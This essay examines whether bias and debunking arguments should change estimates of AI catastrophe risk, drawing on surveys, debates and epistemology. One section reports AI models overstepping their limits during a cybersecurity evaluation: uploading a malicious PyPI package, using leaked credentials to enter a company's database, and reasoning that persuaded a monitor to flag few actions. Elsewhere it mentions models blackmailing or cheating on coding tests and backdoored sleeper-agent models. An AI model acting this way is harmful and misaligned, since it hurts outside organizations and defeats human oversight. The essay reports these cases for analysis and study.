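4. Therefore AI systems will control the future and direct it in ways that are bad for people.

A reader can check for herself that the fourth line more or less follows from the first three, regardless of who wrote the argument or why. She also has to estimate how likely each premise is. She might give the first one 90%, because companies already sell such systems and she has used one. After reading both sides on the second, she decides that the problem looks hard but not hopeless and gives it 40%. She has no idea how an AI system would gain power, so for the third she uses the 50% estimate of a researcher she trusts. If each figure assumes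 that the earlier premises are true, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%.

Then she learns that the researcher's 50% is just what everyone in his office says, and that it hasn't changed in years, whatever the experiments found. She goes back to her own hunch of 20%, and her estimate for the whole argument falls from 18% to about 7%. The argument's four lines are unchanged, and nobody has found a mistake in them. Her estimate should still fall, because it depended on the researcher's 50%, which was never part of the argument.

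Her 40% is harder to assess. She didn't take it from anybody, but two people can read the same papers, agree with every sentence in them, and still reach estimates of 40% and 10%. One may have spent her career in computer security, where clever attackers usually get in, and the other in aviation, where engineers have made a dangerous machine very safe. Both draw on real experience, but there is no track record of extinction forecasts to check, so nobody can tell whose experience is the better guide.

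Judgment also affects how people divide up the question. Someone who thinks a catastrophe requires ten things to go wrong, and gives each an 80% chance, arrives at 11%. Someone who thinks it could happen in any of five independent ways, and gives each a 10% chance, arrives at 41%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and people probably pick up one habit or the other from whatever they read first.

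A theory can also be wrong in a way nobody has noticed. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* is a post by someone who takes the danger seriously but thinks even very good theories have a mixed record. In the comments, the author estimates that catastrophe is about 99% likely if Yudkowsky's theory of AI is correct and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The author gives the theory only a 20% chance of being correct, so the overall estimate is roughly 60%. Another commenter objected that if Yudkowsky has misunderstood intelligence, the mistake is unlikely to make the problem easier. The objection may be right, but doubt about the theory can hardly raise an estimate that starts at 99%.

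The same post recommends partly discounting arguments from people who gain by being believed. A commenter replied, much as Lewis would have, that the technical arguments should mostly "screen off" such considerations, which are more useful for deciding what to read. The commenter was right to say "mostly", because a reader who has checked the AI Impacts argument can ignore everyone's motives when she moves from the premises to the conclusion, but she still has to consider them if she relies on someone else's figure of 50%.

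### Who looks for the arguments

Even a reader who trusts nobody and checks everything depends on other people to find the arguments. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of philosophers, about 15% accepted or leaned toward belief in God, compared with over 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists may believe because they know the arguments best, but believers are also much more likely to choose the subject.

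Research on AI catastrophe attracts people in a similar way. Someone who hears the case for it and puts the chance at one in a million will usually do something else rather than spend ten years perfecting her objections. People who find the case convincing are more likely to make a career of it, and they search hardest for the arguments they expect to find.

If there were 40 good arguments on each side, full-time pessimists might find 30 of theirs while part-time critics found five. A newcomer who read all 35 and found no mistakes would think the arguments favored danger by six to one, when they were evenly balanced. Lewis's advice to work through the sum can't protect her from this error, because nobody has found the other 45 arguments.

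Debates between individuals can mislead for a related reason. Suppose ten skeptics each have a different objection with a 20% chance of defeating the case for catastrophe. Each debates an experienced pessimist, who has heard the objection many times and can show that it is probably wrong, so all ten lose. Yet if the objections are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is only 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

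Pessimists have several answers to this. The search for arguments has diminishing returns, so a tenfold difference in effort matters much less once each side has found its best few dozen. People have also been arguing about AI in public for decades, so a reader who worries about missing objections can look for them. One side may also have more good arguments because it is right, rather than because it searched harder. Biologists have produced far more good arguments for evolution than creationists have against it, mainly because evolution is true. Social pressure can also push people toward dismissing the danger. A person who moves to a city full of worried AI researchers may become worried to fit in, but her old friends may have dismissed the danger for the same reason.

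The answer about diminishing returns is the strongest, but it holds only if both sides have searched seriously for arguments, and much of the criticism of AI pessimism consists of quickly written columns. A newcomer should treat the balance of published arguments as weaker evidence than it looks and move some way back toward the view she held before reading them.

Ambition and loyalty can also bias the search, including on the question of how soon powerful AI will arrive. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI techniques of the day would fall far short of human intelligence. He later recalled that colleagues in the field were afraid to be seen having lunch with him. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. The project missed its main goals, but some American scientists had exaggerated the threat in order to win funding from their own government.

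Someone who knew this history in 2019 could reasonably have suspected that predictions of human-level AI within 20 years were influenced a good deal by fundraising. The suspicion would have been stronger when forecasters said their best reasons had to stay secret because publishing them would help people build such AI. An outsider can't check a secret reason, and a forecaster with no good reasons could make the same claim. But secrecy can be sensible, as it was for physicists who withheld results on nuclear fission in 1940. A forecaster who can't share her reasons can at least publish her estimate and say how much it depends on the secret reasons.

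Some incentives in 2019 also favored cautious forecasts. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding had reason to avoid hype, and both Hinton and LeCun were saying in public that human-level AI was a long way off. Progress since then has been much faster than most skeptics expected, and models can now work on a single task for more than a day without help. A reader who had dismissed the faster forecasts because of the forecasters' motives would have been badly wrong about the technology, even if they were right about the motives.

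### A theory that might fit anything

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's training methods will give future AI systems strange, unintended preferences, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book supports this with parables and an analogy to evolution instead of evidence from real models. They think a theory about how training works should predict something about existing models, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it doesn't, though they don't expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence for inspection.

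Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognizably human failings and fit a theory of human-like drives better than a theory of alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behavior as weak evidence, because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. They call the approach "more theology than science", by which they mean that nobody can test it. This is a different complaint from Thelot's about apocalyptic stories.

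All three critics have a lot to lose if the book is right. They founded Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces for training AI agents. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they wrote that they hoped work would be completely automated as soon as possible. They estimated that the world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large".

How much this should count against their essay depends on the claim. Anyone can check by reading the book whether it makes testable predictions, so the company's prospects have no bearing on that. It takes judgment to decide how reassuring several years of mostly polite chatbots should be, and people who hope to automate the world's labor have a motive to be easily reassured. A reader who has no view on that question and is inclined to adopt theirs should take the motive into account.

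The most detailed reply is S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. points out that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking now. Good behavior would then be about equally likely whether or not the book is right, so it would support neither side. The comparison with the cookies fails for the same reason, because a murderous coworker, unlike a current model, could succeed today. S.K. adds that human-like drives would be little comfort, given what people did in Nazi Germany. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more generally that if the dangerous behavior appears only in very capable systems, it is unreasonable to ask for examples from weaker ones.

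Barnett and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which they resemble Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. Engineers would notice and fix problems during that stage, as they did when they made each generation of chatbots more controllable than the last. S.K. answers with the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others wrote, in which a model goes wrong at the middle stage and nobody notices. A story can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is. The optimists' prediction that gradual fixes will keep working when AI systems can resist them is also untested, as is the prediction that the fixes will fail.

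When nobody can test a claim, people's starting points matter more, and so does where those starting points came from. One reader might begin by giving a theory a 50% chance and another by giving it 1%. If the theory then passes ten independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the first reader ends up above 99.99% and the second at about 99.8%. By then it hardly matters that one of them grew up on science fiction. Without the tests, they would still be at 50% and 1%, and their upbringing might explain most of the difference.

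That gives both of them a reason to be less sure, but it doesn't favor the lower figure. The debunker's claims are often just as hard to test. For example, nobody can check whether Hubinger would still have become alarmed if he had worked somewhere else from the start of his career.

### When models entered real systems

Researchers can do something very similar with an AI model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a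 simulation in their written reasoning.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that diagnosis. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's live database. Its reasoning mostly described all this as part of an elaborate simulation.

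The investigators tested that description, in a way Kahane would have recognized, by showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also restarted the model from points in the record and changed what it had seen. From one of those points, stronger signs that the internet was real led it to write that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but made it no less likely to go ahead. It gave up uploading the package to the real site only when it was told outright in a message that the host was live on the public internet.

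So the model interpreted the same evidence differently when it was in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". People who accuse Hubinger or Andreessen of something similar have no comparable evidence.

Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it cites the incidents to argue for slowing AI development, a policy that Karpf thinks would benefit the company. But it also published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR investigate independently. Readers who distrust the company's interpretation can read the transcript themselves, so they have to take less on trust.

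The incidents support the first premise of the AI Impacts argument, since the models pursued one task for between 10 and 34 hours without guidance. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. This is a small example of Omohundro's point that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources, although a hacking exercise tends to encourage such behavior.

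The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Anthropic hadn't wanted its models to attack strangers, and its testing before release didn't reveal that they would. A monitoring system that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But they found no sign that any model had goals beyond its assigned task, worked with other models or tried to hide what it had done. The models were recklessly trying to finish an exercise, which is very different from acting on the alien preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

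Newer models also did better, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two later models. Training that rewarded models for stopping at legitimate obstacles seemed to help. But whenever the models took severely harmful actions, they had described the situation as fake in some way, which was true this time. Nobody knows how well the results would carry over to real targets.

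The incidents provide almost no evidence about the third premise. Breaking into a company's database is very far from controlling the future, and none of the models faced people who knew about the attack and were determined to stop it. Anthropic calls the incidents "warning shots" and says current training methods can probably fix these particular failures.

The reader who had reached 7% could apply this evidence one premise at a time. If she thinks the incidents were twice as likely if the second premise is true than if it is false, her 40% for that premise rises to 57%. If she thinks the later improvement was only 0.6 times as likely if the premise is true, the 57% falls to 44%, and her overall estimate ends up at about 8%. If she suspects that the newer models have only become better at recognizing tests, she might ignore the improvement and keep the premise at 57%, which would make her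 overall estimate about 10%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the third premise, for which she still has only her hunch.

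## Whether the alleged causes explain who believes what

Debunkers suggest that people's hunches about whether AI systems could take power come from influences such as religion, financial interest and colleagues. Each suggestion is a claim about cause and effect, and most people who make such claims support them with a plausible story and a few examples. If an engineer owns shares in his laboratory but money never influenced his belief, the argument against him fails at the causal premise, even if money would have been a bad influence.

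To show that something explains a belief, a debunker has to show that the belief changes when the supposed cause changes but the evidence stays the same. Suppose a mother thinks her son is the best violinist in the school orchestra. A teacher could play recordings of all the violinists for her without saying who is who. If she still picks her son, her opinion may rest on how well he plays. If she picks him only when she knows which recording is his, then being his mother explains her opinion, because the sound was the same both times. The lawsuit experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues worked this way, since participants all read the same file and were randomly assigned a side to represent.

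The teacher could also change the evidence and keep the cause the same. If the mother still ranks her son first on a recording in which he loses his place and stops, her opinion doesn't depend much on how he plays.

Experimenters can't change researchers' upbringing and are unlikely to give a random half of them valuable shares in AI companies, so the evidence on AI is less direct than an experiment would provide. It comes from the reasons people give, debates between people who disagree, and surveys.

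### The reasons people give

Koçak and colleagues, who broke down LeCun's reasoning about AI assistants, did the same for hundreds of other guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews about science and technology. The September 2026 version of their paper covers 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and split it into conclusions and premises. A third model compared the two versions and wrote a final one.

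The models sorted premises into five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They also added premises that a guest had apparently taken for granted. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligence safe forever to keeping an enormous program free of bugs for a century or more. He never said that nobody has managed this with any complex program, but his argument depends on this claim, so the models added it.

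The corpus contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 7,526 pairs (82%). The researchers then looked for the premises on which the two speakers contradicted each other, and separated root contradictions from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root contradiction.

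People who talk mostly about facts have more chances to disagree about facts, so the study compares each type's share of the roots with its share of the premises.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, past or present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

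Causal claims and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the roots. The excess is 11.5 percentage points for causal claims (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9) and 15.0 points for forecasts (11.1 to 19.0). LeCun and Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final.

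However, these are only the reasons people state. Koçak and colleagues write that what people express "need not coincide with the private reasoning that produced an opinion", and they make no claim about why anyone argues as they do. The violinist's mother would talk about his intonation, and a guest whose fear came from Sunday school, or whose calm came from his shares, would still talk about how fast AI is improving, because that is how people argue on a technology podcast. Bias would also affect forecasts more easily than facts, since nobody can look a forecast up. So disagreement over forecasts is about as likely if the speakers are biased as if they aren't, which makes it weak evidence either way.

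The study does count against explaining the dispute by values. If optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly because they care about different things, value judgments should make up a larger share of the roots than of the premises, but they make up a smaller share. The method can detect disagreements about values. In the debate about AI companions, value judgments made up a third of the contradictions, somewhat more than their share of the premises, though that sample was too small to rule out chance. Optimists and pessimists also used a similar mix of factual and value premises once the researchers controlled for topic.

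It is unclear how far this applies beyond the podcast, because one man chose all the guests, and a guest who drew several conclusions about extinction appears in many more pairs than a guest who drew one. Two doctoral students compared 200 extracted chains of reasoning with the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests that the extraction was mostly accurate. But the percentages in the table also depend on the models' later judgments about who contradicts whom.

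### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps people disagree about AI because they have heard different arguments. If so, their views should move closer together once they have heard the same ones. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a test of this idea that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

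The participants were 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in the field. All 11 had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that also funded the project, recommended many of them.

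The skeptics first read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. The two groups then argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

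Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that ignorance didn't cause the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's case well. The skeptics also expected AI to become very capable. Their median chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the concerned group. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. But the groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) to a broad set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

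The two sides also started from different generalizations. Skeptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants noted that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. A debunker could say that people get such habits of thought from their profession, temperament or friends, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave room for this when they mention "potentially non-epistemic factors". The collaboration can't identify those factors, because it changed only what people had read and discussed, not their upbringing, employer or friends.

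People's beliefs about AI risk may depend partly on what their peers believe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which events before 2030 would most change their minds, and one of the most informative for each group was a change of mind among its own peers. This could reflect conformity, but the researchers think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something important. Participants would give the same answer under either explanation, but a participant could tell which applied to her by asking whether she would still change her mind if her peers refused to say what had convinced them.

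Failure to converge doesn't prove that either group is biased. Someone has no reason to change her estimate when she hears an argument she has already weighed, and she shouldn't change it much when she hears a weak argument for the first time. Unlike the violinist's mother, the three who responded to the news about policy changed their estimates in light of events.

However, participants didn't expect much to change their views soon. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would, on average, bring a typical pair of opponents only 1.2 percentage points closer, from a starting gap of 22.7 points.

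Questioning the same 22 people again would now be a useful test. In a 2022 tournament held by the institute, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. An AI can be good at mathematics without being hostile, so a skeptic needn't become a pessimist because of this result. But a skeptic who expected slow change, and who still puts the risk at 0.12% after several years of much faster change, would need to explain what that estimate depends on.

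### Employers, specialties and reading

Surveys cover many more people than a debate can, but their results can seem to conflict just because the questions were different. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%, which looks alarming beside the London survey, where only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Four versions of the extinction question got similar answers, the highest being 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the 5% wasn't a quirk of wording. But the same researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about disinformation, which is already here. One debunker could therefore try to explain why she is so frightened, and another why she is so calm.

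The London survey gives the profit explanation mixed support. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Hardly any researchers in firms named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organizations. People who profit from data centers might well hold these views. But researchers in firms were also more likely to name jobs (9% compared with 7%) or hype (7% compared with 4%) as their main worry, even though firms profit from hype.

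Researchers' views of the technology made more difference. About half of them agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or the problem of controlling AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So the belief is associated with both more alarm and more enthusiasm, as Torres's picture of a family quarrel would suggest. The survey can't show where researchers got the belief.

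Field found a much larger gap between specialties than between employers. On his five-point question about whether catastrophic risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and people in industry averaged above 3. Industry and academia differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and academics and safety researchers differ by about one and a half. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a fellowship program that also funded the study, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

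It is also where self-selection is most plausible, because people choose to work on safety when they think AI is dangerous. Some surveys select for the belief even more directly. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that critics of AI's present harms, who often call themselves AI ethicists, would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

Field's own explanation is that many skeptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for Omohundro's point about self-protection and resources. The better people knew the term, the less they thought the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (ways of supervising systems more capable than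 their supervisors), 15% thought that humans could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its risks, which would produce the same correlation. Pessimists therefore can't conclude from this result alone that optimism comes from not having read about them. Similarly, few people outside a religion know its technical vocabulary, but believers can't infer from this that outsiders would join if they learned it.

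Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older essay about technological dangers in general, or a news article that mentioned no such danger. Afterward people were slightly more worried on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. This is evidence against the idea that ignorance explains skepticism, but only weak evidence, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text.

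Neither survey separates people by their financial stake in AI. In a better survey, researchers would ask people what they would lose if AI development stopped, and then compare optimists and pessimists who do the same job.

### Expecting the end of the world

If fear of AI is a form of apocalyptic belief, people who expect the world to end soon should be more alarmed about AI than others. Nobody seems to have compared people's religiosity with the probability they give an AI catastrophe. The nearest evidence comes from *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), for which the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

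Participants answered questions about how soon the world will end, whether humans or God will end it, how much control they personally have over this, and whether it will be a good thing. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as AI. Nearly a third of the participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that they tended to rate the risk they had read about as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. This held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), beliefs about the end of the world accounted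 for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought global threats were.

Participants were randomly assigned a danger to read about, so they couldn't choose one they already feared. Yet those who expected the world to end were more alarmed on average, whether they had read about nuclear war or broken supply chains. We would expect this if people had the standing appetite for doom that some of Coxon's critics alleged. The result is some of the best evidence for the folklore explanation of AI fear, at least among the public.

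However, only about 280 people would have read about technology, and the 15% is for all the threats together, not for AI alone. People's opinions about AI may also explain their answers about the apocalypse, rather than the reverse. Someone who finds Omohundro's argument convincing, and concludes that AI will kill everyone within ten years, will say that the end is near and that humans will cause it. The study randomly assigned which risk people read about, but not what they believed about the end of the world, so it can't establish which belief came first.

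Traditional religious belief does not explain AI pessimism well. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought God would bring about the end were less willing to support preventive measures, whereas AI pessimists mostly want more prevention. It also reports that nonreligious people thought the end was further away than religious people did. A defender of the secular eschatology theory can reply that the secular version kept the expectation of an ending but dropped the trust in God. That would fit the survey, but so would the view that AI pessimism has nothing to do with religion.

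Testing the theory on people who work with AI would be harder still, because their work may affect their religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes a study that tracked the religion of 46,680 people from 2009 to 2020. It links greater exposure to AI at work with a loss of faith over time. If a survey found that secular researchers feared AI more than religious ones did, the secular researchers' lack of religion might be a result of their years in the field.

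### People who join and leave

That study compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as how their parents raised them. Someone could study beliefs about AI risk the same way, by questioning researchers before they join a company and again after a year there.

A single survey of a company's staff can't show whether working there made them worried about extinction. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers are worried and that a company hires 150 of them. If the company appeals more to worried people, it might hire 100 of the worried and 50 of the others, and nobody might change their mind. Or it might hire 75 of each, and 25 of the unworried might adopt their colleagues' views within the year. Either way, a survey at the end of the year finds 100 worried employees out of 150. A debunker who says that the office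 made them worried would be wrong about all 100 in the first case.

Questioning people twice would separate these cases, but it wouldn't show why the 25 changed their minds. They may have wanted to fit in, or they may have watched a model do something alarming. Only the first reason would help the debunker.

The beliefs of people who leave are no easier to interpret. Coxon became alarmed enough to resign, so working at two laboratories evidently didn't make him complacent. But one resignation couldn't settle whether changing employers alters beliefs, which is what the debunker wants to know, and in Coxon's case the belief led to the change.

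The reaction to his post enormously increased exposure to the warning between September 7 and September 10, while AI systems stayed much the same. This resembles a natural experiment, in which the supposed cause changes without anybody arranging it. A pollster who had questioned the same people on both dates could have measured how much their beliefs changed. But people's evidence changed along with their exposure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction and put them at 10%, 20% or more, which was new evidence about expert opinion.

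The lottery for H-1B work visas, which the United States uses to decide partly by chance which foreign engineers receive one, would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare applicants who won and went to work at an AI laboratory with applicants who had the same offer but lost. If the winners became more worried than the losers, self-selection couldn't be the reason, because both groups had wanted the job. But the winners would have gained both worried colleagues and early access to new models, and either might have changed their minds.

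The effect of money is easier to isolate. Suppose a company offers to buy back shares, but only from employees who have been there for at least two years. Engineers who have been there for 23 months and 25 months have seen almost the same models and heard almost the same opinions, but only the second group can sell. If that group's average estimate of the risk then rises from 5% to 8% while the other group's stays at 5%, owning the shares had probably been holding it down. The comparison would have to include everyone who was allowed to sell, even those who kept their shares, because the people most eager to sell might already have been growing worried. There would probably be only a few dozen people on each side of the cutoff, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and they would have to be willing to tell a researcher what they thought of their employer's product.

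## Whether people can judge the biases of their opponents

Until somebody runs such a study, people who accuse their opponents of bias must rely mostly on their own impressions. An optimist feels entitled to ignore Hubinger because he works among people worried about AI risk, and a pessimist feels the same about LeCun because he owns an AI company. Whether they are right to do so depends on how well people can tell who is biased.

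Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, doubts that they can do it well enough. He examines the reasoning that lets people keep an opinion when someone equally intelligent and well informed rejects it. It has a premise and a conclusion:

1. Bias premise: this person is biased about the question.
2. Debunking conclusion: there is reason to put less confidence in what this person says about it.

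Kahane's schema is about whether a believer's own confidence is justified, whereas this argument is about how far other people should trust him. Suppose a pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% meets an equally capable colleague who puts it at 1%. Philosophers disagree about whether she should move a long way toward his figure, but they agree that she can move less if she has good reason to think he is biased. If he is biased, she has reason to trust him less, because a biased person tends to form inaccurate opinions or handle evidence badly, even if he happens to be right this time. The difficult step is showing that he is biased.

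### Four ways to argue that someone is biased

Ballantyne rejects what he calls the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and infers from this that the opponent is biased. A pessimist might reason that AI is dangerous, so her colleague who denies it is mistaken, and that he must be biased because he isn't stupid, has read the same papers and hasn't made a slip. Ballantyne objects that this strategy would let anyone dismiss anybody, including people who know far more than they do. It also gives the pessimist no independent reason to suspect her colleague, who could use the same argument to conclude that she is biased.

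Kelly makes a similar-sounding claim in *Bias*, that reason often requires us to believe that people who disagree with us are biased, even if we know nothing about their psychology. He defines bias roughly as a systematic departure from some standard, such as accuracy. If the pessimist has good grounds for her estimate, and a columnist has dismissed every alarming experiment for five years, she can hardly avoid thinking that he errs consistently in one direction. But she infers his bias from her own view of AI, so she can't also use it to defend that view against his disagreement.

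The case for calling opponents biased is stronger when the evidence against them is overwhelming. Some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever and have seen the photographs taken from space, so some kind of bias is a reasonable explanation of why they still think the Earth is flat. But nobody can observe the future, and neither optimists nor pessimists have evidence about extinction that would compel every reasonable person to agree with them.

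Other people rely on self-knowledge to judge that their opponents are biased. The philosopher Richard Fumerton wrote that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and that this gives him a more neutral perspective on philosophy and politics. By this reasoning, if one side of a dispute is biased and he isn't, his opponents must be. Fumerton admitted that this made him sound like "a bit of a jerk", but Ballantyne thinks most people reason this way and are less candid about it.

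People seldom feel their own biases. Ballantyne compares bias to hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs pilots' reasoning at high altitude without their noticing. In the early twentieth century, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. On one occasion, onlookers saw that the two men inside were blue and shaking, and let some air back in. One of the men wrote indignantly, in a barely legible note, "some bastard has turned tap". Because a pilot with hypoxia can feel clear-headed, she needs an oxygen meter to check whether she can trust her judgment. Similarly, a pessimist or an optimist who claims to be neutral needs evidence other than a feeling of neutrality.

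Ballantyne's remaining strategy is the most promising. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, someone at a high-school music contest thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. His opinion now deserves less weight because fathers are poor judges of their own children's playing, and that reason holds whichever of the two played better.

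Now suppose that Aksel's father judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favor his own students. That might offset the effect of being a father. Ballantyne calls this an enlightening factor, and it means that finding a source of bias is not enough. In full, the strategy requires good reason to believe that:

1. a certain factor tends to bias judgments about the question;
2. the factor applies to the person who disagrees;
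3. nothing the accuser knows of counteracts it; and
4. the accuser has looked properly for something that might.

Ballantyne added the fourth condition because anyone can meet the third by not looking. The accuser also must not be subject to the same factor, or the strategy "will explode in our hands".

### Hubinger and LeCun

An optimist could discount Hubinger's estimate by arguing that his worried colleagues biased it. Colleagues plausibly influence people's estimates of danger, though nobody has measured by how much. This seems to apply to Hubinger, but not quite in the way critics of Anthropic suppose. He was already worried in 2019, years before he joined the company, when he co-wrote a paper on how a trained system could end up pursuing a goal its makers never intended. He then worked for several years at the institute Yudkowsky founded, where the staff were at least as worried as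 Anthropic's.

A possible enlightening factor is that Hubinger runs experiments that could prove him wrong. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever they saw a secret cue, then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behavior. The training mostly failed, but it could have succeeded, and outsiders could examine the result. However, Hubinger chose which experiment to run, and its result doesn't by itself give a probability of extinction. An optimist could reasonably give his figure somewhat less weight for these reasons, but could not reasonably ignore it.

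A pessimist could name LeCun's financial stake in AI. There is better evidence that this factor biases people, since researchers have measured the effect of interests on drug trials and on predictions about lawsuits, although not on forecasts of extinction. It clearly applies to LeCun, but he also knows the technology as well as almost anyone. While he was still at Meta, he said publicly that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, even though the company was spending heavily on them. He therefore probably doesn't just believe whatever suits his employer. That opinion may suit him better now that he is trying to build an alternative, so his stake, too, is a reason to discount his view of the risk but not to dismiss it.

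An engineer at Anthropic who dismisses LeCun because he owns an AI company probably owns shares in one herself. She might answer that her shares bias her toward optimism, and that she is pessimistic despite them. Weiss-Blatt would reply that fear is good for business, so the shares bias her toward pessimism. Ballantyne says people judge others with rough "abstract theories" of what biases whom, and that these theories are often unreliable. Here, the engineer and Weiss-Blatt each have a plausible theory, but they disagree even about the direction of the bias.

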